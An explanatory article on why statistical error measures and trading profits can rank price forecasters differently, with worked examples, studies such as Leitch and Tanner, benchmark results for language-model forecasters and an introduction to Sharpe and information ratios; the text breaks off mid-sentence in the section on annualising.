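# Profit-based and statistical measures for evaluating price forecasters

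## Price forecasts, trading positions and the two kinds of score

A price forecaster is a person, a statistical model or a machine-learned model that predicts the future price of something people trade, such as a share, a currency, a barrel of oil or an hour of electricity. People who buy or build forecasts can judge forecasters with two kinds of measure. Statistical measures compare each forecast with what the price then did and summarise the errors. Profit-based measures calculate how much money someone would have made or lost by trading on the forecasts.

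Statistical and profit-based scores do not always agree. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms that care only about profit pay for professional forecasts when the usual error statistics often show a naive model doing about as well. They argued that these statistics have little to do with what a forecast earns, and when they measured profits directly, they found only very weak relationships between the two. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, made the more general point that people make forecasts for use in decisions, so the right accuracy measure depends on the losses that errors cause the person deciding. For a trader, that means measuring the money made or lost by trading on the forecast.

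### What a forecaster puts out

The plainest output is a price: a share costs $50 today and will cost $51 in a week. Researchers mostly work with the return instead, the percentage change in a price over a period. If $P_t$ is the price at time $t$ and $h$ is the number of periods ahead, the return is

$$R_{t,h} = \frac{P_{t+h} - P_t}{P_t}$$

so a move from $50 to $51 is a return of +2%. Traders count small returns in basis points (bp), hundredths of a percent, which makes it 200 bp. Subtracting the interest that safe assets paid over the same period gives the excess return.

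A return forecast can be converted into a price forecast, and vice versa. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a language model researches a stock using tools for prices, indicators and news, then forecasts the stock's log return over a horizon of 1 to 126 trading days. (The log return is the natural logarithm of the later price divided by the earlier one; for small moves it is almost the same as the percentage change.) The price forecast is today's price times the exponential of the forecast log return. Whether prices or returns are scored still matters, because prices seldom move far in a day. A forecaster who just repeats today's price will look impressively close on a chart of price levels while giving a trader no useful information.

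Some forecasters predict only the direction of a price change. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) sets the target to 1 if the exchange rate is higher $h$ hours later and to 0 otherwise. Its models estimate the probability of a rise, then apply a threshold to predict up or down.

Correct forecasts of a share's most likely direction and its expected return can disagree. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of gaining 1% and a 40% chance of losing 2%. It will probably go up, but its expected return is −0.2%. *Benchmarking System One Models for Time-Series Decision Making* (2026) makes the more general point that the mean of the future distribution and the probability above a threshold summarise different aspects of that distribution.

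Some evaluations require more detailed forecasts. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out financial research, has separate tasks for giving bear, base and bull price targets, ranking companies in an industry by expected excess return, and predicting a direction with its probability. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long live contest in which entrants estimated the probability that each of 100 assets would have a return in the lowest fifth of the group, the next fifth, and so on up. A full probability distribution is the most informative output, since the mean, the probability of a rise and the chance of a disastrous loss can all be calculated from it.

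### From forecast to position to profit

A forecast can make money only if someone trades on it. The trader then holds a position, which CME Group, the futures exchange operator, describes as "a market commitment". A buyer has a long position, which gains when the price rises, and a seller has a short position, which gains when the price falls. Going short on shares usually means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If a trader sells at $100 and buys back at $97, the profit is $3 a share. Positions can be written as signed numbers: +1 for one unit long, −1 for one unit short and 0 for no position.

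A trading rule turns the forecast into a position. The simplest rule holds one unit in the direction of the forecast, whatever its size. Another holds more when the forecast is larger. Forecasts that compare assets suit a long-short portfolio, which buys the assets with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. In *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026), a neural network estimates, for every company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, the probability that its return will beat that day's median. The rule buys the $k$ stocks with the highest probability and shorts the $k$ stocks with the lowest. If the whole market drops by the same amount, the gain on the shorts cancels the loss on the longs, so the portfolio's return depends on how well the stocks were ranked.

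If the forecast is a full distribution, the trading rule can also set the size of the position by weighing expected gain against risk. Wright (2026) warns in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* that an overconfident forecast then leads to positions that are too large.

*Towards Financial World Modeling* (Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues, 2026) lists six choices involved in turning a return forecast into a trading result, including which stocks to consider, whether to trade all of them or only the extreme fifth or tenth, how to weight them and how often to rebalance. Combining the options gave 2,448 ways to trade on one set of forecasts. Changing the trading rule moved the risk-adjusted result substantially more than changing the forecasting model did, so a profit always reflects both the forecaster and the rule.

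Once the positions are fixed, the arithmetic is short. Gross profit, meaning profit before trading costs, is the sum of position times return:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, r_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the position over period $t$, which the trader must choose before knowing the return $r_t$. With several assets, the M6 organisers multiplied each asset's weight by its return and summed across assets to get the portfolio's return for the day. They converted this to a log return before adding up the days, to account for reinvested gains and losses. Adding plain percentage returns instead assumes the trader stakes the same sum every day, which gives a slightly different total.

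Most trading results in research come from a backtest, a simulation of what a rule would have earned on past data. A major weakness of backtests is that the past is already known, so a model with enough adjustable parameters will fit even the patterns that arose by chance. Researchers therefore separate the in-sample data used to build or choose the model from out-of-sample data that was not used for either purpose.

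Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, carefully separated training data from test data. In the first round, the models were trained on data from 2005–2019, data from 2019–2020 determined when to stop training, and only 2020–2022 counted toward the score. Two later rounds moved these windows forward. About a fifth of the stocks were left out of training altogether. M6 was stricter still, because teams submitted their forecasts and positions before the four weeks on which they were scored.

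### Scores for the forecast itself

Let $f_t$ be the forecast and $r_t$ the return that followed. The error is $e_t = r_t - f_t$, and three standard summaries of $T$ errors are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum e_t^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum |e_t|$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is by far the most common statistical measure, according to Diebold and Lopez. Squaring makes one miss of 2 percentage points count as much as four misses of 1 point. Root mean squared error (RMSE) converts the result back into percentage points without changing how forecasters rank. Mean absolute error (MAE) counts every point of error equally.

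An MSE of 1.02 means little alone, since a calm market gives everyone small errors. Out-of-sample R² fixes this by comparing the forecaster with a simple benchmark forecast $b_t$:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - f_t)^2}{\sum (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

The out-of-sample R² is positive when the forecaster has a smaller squared error than the benchmark, and negative when its error is larger. Studies use different benchmarks, so each R² needs to be reported with its benchmark. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested whether dividend yields, interest rates and similar variables could forecast the American stock market better than the historical average return, calculated from data running from 1871 to the period before the forecast. Several could not, and the positive R² values were small. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R²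 and Directional Accuracy*, used a forecast of no change as the benchmark.

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the sign of the move right. If $N$ is the number of periods in which the forecaster made a call, then

$$\text{DA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sign}(f_t) = \text{sign}(r_t)\right]$$

For shares, 50% is often the wrong benchmark for directional accuracy, because a rule that always predicts "up" can do much better. Cheung's fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, seemed to get about 80% of directions right. When Cheung recreated the conditions on a larger set of stocks, always predicting "up" was right 70.4% of the time at a horizon of about six months, while the model was right 62.6% of the time. The exchange-rate paper guards against this problem with two baselines, one that always predicts the more frequent direction and one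 that repeats the last direction observed.

Directional accuracy and R² look like separate matters, but Zhang derived a link between them. If a forecaster makes the best possible use of its directional skill, and is no more likely to be right on big moves than on small ones, then against a no-change benchmark

$$R^2_{OOS} = \kappa\,(2\,\text{DA} - 1)^2$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how returns spread out; Zhang estimated 0.55 for the S&P 500. A hit rate of 55% then corresponds to an R² of about half a percent, and 60% to about 2%. With so little room above zero, a slightly wrong scale or a few unlucky days are enough to push the measured R² below it. So a modest hit rate beside a negative R², a pairing that turns up often in finance, need not be a contradiction.

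The last statistical score is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecast and realised returns. Merchant and colleagues use the version based on ranks: at each moment they rank the stocks by forecast, rank them again by the return that followed, and correlate the two rankings,

$$\text{IC}_t = \text{corr}\left(\text{rank}(f_{i,t}),\ \text{rank}(r_{i,t})\right)$$

across all stocks $i$, then average over time. An IC of 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none. Real values are tiny. For returns over the next fifteen minutes, their best model reached about 0.03, and a network with random, untrained weights already gave 0.017 after a simple regression on its outputs. Unlike MSE, the IC does not depend on the scale of the forecasts or on whether they are all too high or too low.

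### Ten days, three forecasters

In this invented example for comparing the scores, one asset has the ten daily returns below, in percent. Forecaster A predicts +0.1 every day. Forecaster B predicts large moves, mostly downward. Forecaster C predicts every small move exactly, but on days 3, 6 and 9 it forecasts 0 and so does not trade. Each forecaster holds one unit in the direction of its forecast, and its total return is the sum of its daily returns.

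| Day | Return | A forecasts | B forecasts | C forecasts | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −3 | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +3 | 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 | 0 |
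| 7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.5 | | | | −0.5 | +4.9 | +1.8 |

The R² uses a forecast of zero as its benchmark. The IC is a rank correlation over the ten days because there is only one asset.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
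| MSE | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| RMSE | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| MAE | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| R² against zero | −2% | −30% | +5% |
| Direction right | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Rank IC | undefined | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Gross profit | −0.5% | +4.9% | +1.8% |

Forecaster C has the lowest error on every measure and always predicts the direction correctly. B has the highest error on every measure and predicts the direction correctly half the time, yet it earns 490 bp, compared with 180 bp for C. A has lower error than B and predicts the direction correctly more often, but it is the only one that loses money.

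Some of these scores are easy to misread. A called seven of the ten days correctly because it always forecasts a rise and the price rose on seven days. R² depends on the benchmark: if the asset's historical average return had been +0.1% a day, A's forecasts would have matched the historical-average benchmark and its R² would have been 0%, while C's would have risen to 7%. C's R² is small even though it forecast seven days perfectly, because the other three days account for about 95% of the total squared movement.

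B's MSE is very high largely because of a constant bias, with forecasts that are on average 0.75 points below the returns. Adding 0.75 to each forecast would lower the MSE to 0.74, the best of the three, and raise the R² from −30% to +26%, though one could only know to do this with hindsight. Every forecast would keep its sign, so B would make the same trades and earn the same 4.9%. The IC would not change either.

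The profit column has its own weakness because it depends on the one-unit rule. A trader who instead held one unit for each percentage point of forecast would have made 15.5% with B and about 0.5% with C, and lost 0.05% with A. The ranking would be the same, but the gaps would be much larger.

The two kinds of score can also conflict for real forecasters. In a worked exercise from The Economics Network, a British service for economics lecturers, one forecast has a mean squared error (MSE) of 11 and another has an MSE of 44,558, but only the second passes a test of whether its signs match those of the outcomes.

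M6 is better evidence because it scored the same teams on both forecasts and investments. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark (a 20% chance for every fifth) and 47 beat the investment benchmark (equal long positions in all 100 assets) on risk-adjusted returns. Eleven beat both, about the number expected if the two abilities were unrelated (38 × 47 / 163). A team's rank on one measure was therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other. This does not show that good forecasts are useless to investors, because the data cover only one year and teams did not have to base their positions on their own forecasts.

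In the ten-day example, every position follows mechanically from a forecast, yet the two kinds of score still rank the three forecasters differently. Gross profit also leaves out how unevenly the money arrived and what the trades would have cost. Trading costs matter here because C changes its position almost every day, while A never does.

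## Why an accurate forecast can lose money

In the ten-day example, forecaster A had smaller errors than B and still lost money. Studies of real forecasts in the 1980s also found that profits had little to do with the size of the errors. *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) describes two of them, Figlewski and Urich's 1983 study of money supply forecasts and Hein and Spudeck's 1988 study of forecasts of an overnight bank lending rate. The best-known paper on the question is Leitch and Tanner's 1991 study of Treasury bill interest rates.

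### The interest-rate study and its successors

Treasury bills are short-term debt of the American government. Their price falls when the interest rate rises, so a trader can use a forecast of the rate to decide whether to buy or sell. Leitch and Tanner used several trading rules. Under one of them, roughly, the trader buys one contract if the forecast points to a higher price, sells one if it points to a lower price, and keeps the position until the forecast changes direction. They found that root mean squared error was only weakly related to profit. The relationship was not statistically significant and often had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasts with larger errors earned more. Directional accuracy did correlate significantly with profit.

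Leitch and Tanner (1995) later turned to forecasts of American national output in *Professional economic forecasts*. Professional forecasts had again looked little better than a no-change forecast on error measures, but they clearly beat the cheap models when judged by whether they predicted the direction of change correctly.

Acar (1993), in *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting*, calculated how strongly forecast accuracy correlates with profit when returns are normally distributed and unpredictable and a trader holds one unit in the direction of the forecast. The correlation between one period's squared error and its profit is strongest, at −0.56, when the forecasts vary as much as the returns do. It is −0.20 for a forecast from a 5-day moving average of prices and −0.002 for a 100-day average. The correlation between getting the direction right and profit is 0.80 for every forecasting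 rule. The trader gains the size of the move when right and loses it when wrong, so this correlation equals the average size of a move divided by the standard deviation of returns, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for a normal distribution.

These correlations describe how error and profit move together from one period to the next, mostly because of luck, so they don't mean that error is irrelevant. Acar also showed that, for normally distributed returns, the forecast with the smallest possible expected squared error earns the largest expected profit. But every real model is slightly wrong, and a mistake that barely raises the error can cut profit substantially. In one of Acar's cases, returns contain a weak trend that lasts 40 days on average, but the forecaster assumes 5 days. This raises the MSE by about half a percent and cuts the yearly profit from 13.06% to 9.63%.

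Dorfman and McIntosh ran a more practical test using quarterly hog price forecasts from an economic model, a purely statistical model and a pair of university experts. Each quarter, a simulated trader followed whichever source had the best record over the previous four quarters and traded one futures contract of 40,000 pounds. Over 64 quarters, the trader earned an average of $341 a quarter after costs when choosing the source by lowest MSE, and $669 when choosing by past profit. Quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 or more, so each average has a standard error of about $260. The difference is consistent with Leitch and Tanner's result but could be due to chance.

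### Forecasting the price level

Repeating today's price looks accurate on a chart of price levels, and it also earns a very high R². Take a share that starts at $100 and moves up or down by $1 each day on the toss of a fair coin. Nobody can make money forecasting it. Someone who repeats yesterday's price misses by exactly $1 every day, so the MSE is 1. Meanwhile the price wanders, and over $T$ days its variance around its own average will typically be about $T/6$. With 800 days that is 133, and the usual R², which uses the average price as its benchmark, comes to

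$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{133} \approx 0.99$$

The score is high because the benchmark is the average price over the whole test. That average is a poor forecast for a price that wanders, so almost any forecast that stays near yesterday's price will beat it.

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) reports price-level scores for several machine-learning models on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 800 trading days. The R² values range from 0.956 to 0.993. The best model for the closing price has an R² of 0.984 and an average error of 0.79%, which is roughly how far the index moves on an ordinary day. Forecasts would score about as well on a share whose daily moves were decided by coin toss, even though nobody could predict its direction.

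A model that forecasts the next price as today's price plus or minus a few cents of random noise can easily lose money. The noise barely changes the R², but its sign decides whether the trader buys or sells. The trades are therefore random, and trading costs make them lose money steadily.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, blame three habits for inflated results in deep-learning studies of stock prices. Researchers smooth the test prices before comparing them with the forecasts, leave out the no-change forecast, or report only the best of many training runs. Any one of these can change the reported RMSE on a daily index by a factor of ten. Together they can make a forecast appear to cut the error by 30–40% when it is no better than repeating today's closing price.

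Scoring returns instead of prices, or using a no-change forecast as the benchmark, removes this illusion but doesn't guarantee that the ranking is useful to a trader. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) ran 918 experiments in which the choice of model architecture explained nearly all of the variance and the random starting point of training explained at most 0.04%, so the differences between architectures were repeatable. Yet directional accuracy averaged 50.08% across 54 combinations of model, market category and horizon, and it did not differ meaningfully from 50% in any of them.

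### Right on small moves, wrong on large ones

Forecaster A loses money for another reason. It is right on seven days out of ten, but the average gain on those days is 0.47% and the average loss on the other three is 1.27%. If a trader gains $W$ on average when right and loses $L$ when wrong, the hit rate needed to break even is

$$p^* = \frac{L}{W + L}$$

A needs to be right 1.27 / (0.47 + 1.27), or 73%, of the time to break even, so 70% isn't enough. B has an average gain of 1.2% and an average loss of 0.22%, so it needs to be right only 15% of the time, and it is right half the time.

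Jordà and Taylor (2011), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, give a more extreme case: a trader who gets 99 one-cent trades right and a single one-dollar trade wrong is 99% accurate and loses a cent. They also built an example in which RMSE does not distinguish the more profitable of two signals. A currency returns −2%, −1%, +1% or +2% with equal probability. One signal forecasts the 1% moves perfectly and adds heavy random noise to the 2% moves. The other forecasts the 2% moves perfectly and adds the same noise to the 1% moves. Both have an RMSE of 7.07. The first gets the direction right more often, 79.0% of the time against 77.0%, but earns less, 0.66% per period against 1.04%.

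The same hit rate can also be worth very different amounts in different markets. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated forecasters with a set accuracy by placing correct and incorrect calls at random through the trading year. With 1988 prices and after costs, a forecaster who was right 55% of the time lost about $1,700 a year on one corn contract and made about $6,400 on one soybean contract.

### Forecasts on the wrong scale

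Multiplying every forecast by ten leaves its sign unchanged, and leaves the ranking of days or assets unchanged too. A trader who uses only the sign or the ranking makes the same trades and the same profit. The MSE can become dreadful. To see why, it helps to split it into three parts. Let $\bar f$ and $\bar r$ be the average forecast and return, $s_f$ and $s_r$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. Then

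$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar f - \bar r)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(s_f - \rho s_r)^2}_{\text{scale}} + \underbrace{(1-\rho^2)\,s_r^2}_{\text{correlation}}$$

The bias part is large when forecasts are too high or too low on average. The scale part is large when they vary too much or too little for their skill. Only the correlation part measures how well the forecasts move with the returns, and shifting or stretching the forecasts cannot reduce it.

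Suppose returns average zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and a forecast has a correlation of 0.1 with them, which would be good for daily data. On the right scale, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1% and an MSE of 0.99, slightly better than the 1.00 from always forecasting zero. Multiplying them by ten raises the scale part of the MSE from 0 to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the total to 1.80, so the R² relative to the zero forecast drops from +1% to −80%.

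Here is the split for the ten-day example.

| Forecaster | Bias | Scale | Correlation | MSE | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | −0.5% |
| B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.30 | +4.9% |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 | +1.8% |

B has the worst MSE but by far the smallest correlation part. Someone who knew how to correct B's bias and scale would have cut its MSE from 1.30 to 0.17. C has the best MSE mostly because its forecasts are small, and small forecasts are rarely far from small returns.

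Scale stops being harmless once the trader uses it to decide how much to hold, which is why Wright warned about overconfident forecasts.

Acar gives an example in which an asset's true average return is 5% a year and a forecaster estimates 20%. A trader who follows the forecast buys and earns 5% a year on average, the same as someone who knew the true figure. If a second forecaster estimates −5%, that estimate is more accurate, since it is off by 10 points instead of 15, but a trader who follows it goes short and loses 5% a year on average.

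### Which side of the market price

In Acar's example the dividing line is zero, but for a bet on an event it is the market price.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events that people bet on at Kalshi, an American prediction market. A "yes" contract there pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. Prophet Arena scores each forecast with the Brier score, which is the MSE for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

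Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the contract costs 0.50. One forecaster says 0.45 and another says 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

$$0.6\,(0.45-1)^2 + 0.4\,(0.45-0)^2 = 0.2625$$

$$0.6\,(0.9-1)^2 + 0.4\,(0.9-0)^2 = 0.33$$

so 0.45 is the better forecast. (In their proof, Yang and colleagues subtract these figures from 1, so "higher" there means better.) But 0.45 is below the price, so a trader who believes it bets against the event, and wins 50 cents with probability 0.4 and loses 50 cents with probability 0.6. That is an average loss of 10 cents per contract. A trader who believes 0.9 buys the "yes" contract and makes 10 cents on average.

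Any forecast above 0.5 would earn the same 10 cents, whether it was 0.51 or 0.99, and any forecast below 0.5 would lose 10 cents. The Brier score instead depends on how far the forecast is from 0.6. A forecaster who copies the market price scores 0.25, better than both others, but has no reason to trade.

Prophet Arena's results also show only a weak link between accuracy and profit. They cover 1,367 events settled before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. For each contract, a simulated trader staked $1 on whichever side looked cheaper relative to the model's probability. Across the full table's 24 rows, one of which is for the market's own prices, the rank correlation between Brier score and average return is about 0.17.

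| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Returned per $1 staked | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | $0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.884 | 14 |

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but lost less money than Grok-4. Every row of the full table shows a loss, including GPT-5's, even though its Brier score was slightly better than the market's. The exact order of the returns is not very reliable, because many of the models are only a cent or two apart and most of the 95% confidence intervals extend 4 to 12 cents on either side. Some of the disagreement between the Brier and return rankings is probably noise in the returns.

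### When an error measure and a payoff agree

In each of these cases, someone has to choose between a few actions, and the forecast matters only if it affects that choice. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by the average value that the decision maker gets from them. Their later article, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, illustrates this with a problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

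For a trader, the states could be a rise or a fall in a share, and the actions could be buying it or staying out. Say the share gains $g$ in a rise and loses $\ell$ in a fall, and staying out earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a rise, buying pays on average when $pg > (1-p)\ell$, which means

$$p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

This threshold is the break-even hit rate applied to a single decision. For a prediction-market contract, $g$ is one minus the price and $\ell$ is the price, so the threshold equals the price.

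The share described earlier gains 1% with probability 0.6 and loses 2% otherwise. Buying it is profitable on average only if the probability of a gain is above 2/3, so the right decision is to stay out. A forecast of 0.68 is only 0.08 too high, but it leads the trader to buy a share that loses 0.2% on average, whereas a much less accurate forecast of 0.05 would have kept the trader out.

The same set-up shows when a statistical score ranks forecasters in the order of their profits. Let $\pi$ be the share of periods in which the price rises, $H$ the share of rises in which the forecaster says "buy", and $F$ the share of falls in which the forecaster says "buy". The average payoff is

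$$\pi g H - (1-\pi)\,\ell F$$

If gains and losses are all the same size, ranking forecasters by the profit from following their "buy" forecasts gives the same order as ranking them by directional accuracy. Otherwise the two rankings can differ. For example, in 100 weeks with 60 rises of 1% and 40 falls of 2%, a forecaster who says "buy" in 54 of the rises and 28 of the falls is right in 66 weeks but loses 2% in total. A more cautious forecaster who says "buy" in 24 of the rises and 4 of the falls is right in only 60 weeks but makes 16%.

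Weather forecasters have long used the Kuipers score, $H - F$. In their later article, Granger and Pesaran connected it to the market-timing tests used in finance, which check whether a forecaster's calls of up and down beat chance. The payoff formula shows that the score ranks forecasters by profit exactly when $\pi g = (1-\pi)\ell$, which means that simply holding the share earns nothing on average. Meteorologists have an equivalent result for people deciding whether to pay for protection against bad weather. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that a forecast's value equals the Kuipers score when the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents matches the event's usual frequency.

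Squared error has its own matching decision. As Granger and Machina (2006) explain in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, the decision maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints together determine the right loss function. Consider a trader who values a position $w$ at its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, $w\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sigma^2 w^2$. Here $\mu$ is the true expected return, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\lambda$ is how much the trader dislikes risk. Someone who believes the forecast $f$ will hold $w = f/(\lambda\sigma^2)$, and the value of doing so works out as

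$$\frac{\mu^2 - (f-\mu)^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

A forecast's value to this trader falls as the squared distance between the forecast and the true expected return grows. If the variance stays constant, the trader should therefore prefer the forecaster with the lower expected MSE. A lower expected MSE no longer guarantees a more valuable forecast if the trader always trades one unit, whatever the size of the forecast.

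### Weighting direction by the size of the move

Plain directional accuracy counts a tiny move as much as a crash, so several authors want to weight each call by how far the price then moved. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) builds on a loss function by Granger, Pesaran and Skouras and argues that a score for directional forecasts should include the sign and size of the actual change. It also finds this loss less sensitive to outlying forecasts than traditional loss functions, which makes sense because a forecast of +300% counts as "up", just like a forecast of +0.3%.

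In the ten-day example, the price moves by 7.1 points in total if every move counts as positive. A called 3.3 of those points correctly, or 46%, and B called 6.0 correctly, or 85%. A's 70% hit rate has become worse than a coin toss. For a trader who always holds one unit, the link to profit is exact:

$$\text{gross profit} = (2 \times \text{weighted hit rate} - 1) \times \text{total movement}$$

With B, that gives (2 × 0.845 − 1) × 7.1 = 4.9.

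A forecaster who always says "up" in a rising market can still get a high weighted hit rate. Jordà and Taylor therefore score rises and falls separately, measuring the share of the total movement in each direction that the forecaster correctly predicted. A predicted 100% of the rises and 0% of the falls, as anyone would by always buying, so A shows no skill. B predicted 67% of the rises and 100% of the falls.

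*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates language models that forecast how markets will react to economic announcements. It uses a size-weighted score alongside a squared-error score because a few large events can dominate squared errors, and because the sign of the forecast decides whether a trade placed before the announcement makes money. GPT-5 was at the top on both scores.

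Weighting by size reduces the influence of large events but doesn't remove it. In the ten-day example, the three biggest days dominate the total squared movement and still make up 75% of the total movement. A weighted hit rate therefore depends on those three days much more than a plain hit rate does. For the one-unit trader, it can't be steadier than gross profit because it contains the same information.

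## Sharpe and Sortino ratios: return per unit of risk

In the ten-day example, forecaster B earned 4.9% and forecaster C earned 1.8%. But a trader who borrowed enough to hold three units instead of one would have made 5.4% from C's forecasts. This borrowing, called leverage, multiplies losses as well as gains, so profit depends on how much the trader was willing to hold as well as on how good the forecasts were.

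A fairer comparison gives both traders the same risk. The standard deviation of daily results was 0.92% for B and 0.15% for C. If C's positions had been about 6.2 times as large, C would have had the same standard deviation as B and earned 11.2%, more than twice B's profit.

### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns. If $r_t$ is the strategy's return in period $t$ and $r_{f,t}$ is the interest on safe assets, then

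$$x_t = r_t - r_{f,t}, \qquad \text{Sharpe} = \frac{\bar{x}}{s_x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $x_t$ and $s_x$ their standard deviation. The American economist William Sharpe introduced it in 1966 as the "reward-to-variability ratio", a forward-looking measure that used expected returns. As Kidd explains in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* (2011), people later began to calculate it from past returns too. Sharpe's 1994 revision allowed any suitable benchmark in place of the interest rate, and used the standard deviation of the difference between the two returns.

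Subtracting interest is what makes the ratio immune to borrowing. Suppose a trader holds $k$ times their own capital and borrows the other $k-1$ at the safe rate. Their return is $k r_t - (k-1) r_{f,t}$, and after subtracting the interest rate it becomes

$$k\,(r_t - r_{f,t})$$

Multiplying a position by $k$ multiplies both the average excess return and the standard deviation by $k$, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. For example, a strategy that returns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 12%, when interest is 2%, has a Sharpe ratio of 6/12 = 0.5. If the trader doubles the position by borrowing at 2%, the return is 14% and the standard deviation is 24%, so the ratio is 12/24, still 0.5. Without subtracting interest, the ratio would appear to fall from 0.67 to 0.58. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, subtract no interest for a long-short portfolio,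 because selling the shorts pays for the longs and the trader puts up no money.

In *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, Sharpe compares two funds. Fund Y has an expected return of 11% and a standard deviation of 10%. Fund X has a higher expected return but a standard deviation of 15%. Putting two thirds of the money in X and the rest in Treasury bills gives the same standard deviation as Y, with an expected return of 12%. X is therefore the better choice at any level of risk, provided the investor can borrow at the Treasury bill rate to take more risk than X has by itself.

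Sharpe says the ratio is for someone who will pick only one fund. A trader who already follows one forecaster and is considering a second also needs to know how correlated their returns are. Suppose the first has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the second has 0.5. If their returns are uncorrelated, the best mix of the two has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.12. If the correlation is 0.5, adding the second forecaster cannot raise the ratio above 1.

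### Measuring against a benchmark

Many fund managers have the job of beating a particular index, such as the S&P 500, so comparing them with Treasury bills would give them credit for the market's own rise. The information ratio replaces the interest rate with the benchmark's return $b_t$:

$$a_t = r_t - b_t, \qquad \text{information ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}}{s_a}$$

The difference $a_t$ is the active return, and its standard deviation $s_a$ is the tracking error. Kidd cites Grinold and Kahn, who rated an information ratio of 0.5 as good and 1.0 as exceptional, but also Goodwin, who found that very few managers sustained 0.5 over ten years. The ratio depends heavily on the benchmark. Goodwin found that managers had lower ratios against the S&P 500 than against the Russell 1000, another index of large American companies.

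The information ratio can reverse a ranking by Sharpe ratio. In the ten-day example, holding the asset throughout is a natural benchmark. A does this, so its active return is zero every day and it has no information ratio. B's information ratio is 0.33 a day and C's is 0.23, although C has a much higher Sharpe ratio. C stays out of the market on the three days with the biggest moves, which keeps its returns steady but makes them very different from the benchmark's on those days.

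### Annualising

A Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the period, so people usually convert it to a yearly figure. If returns in different periods are unrelated, the average return over $N$ periods is $N$ times as large and so is the variance. The standard deviation therefore grows only by $\sqrt{N}$, and

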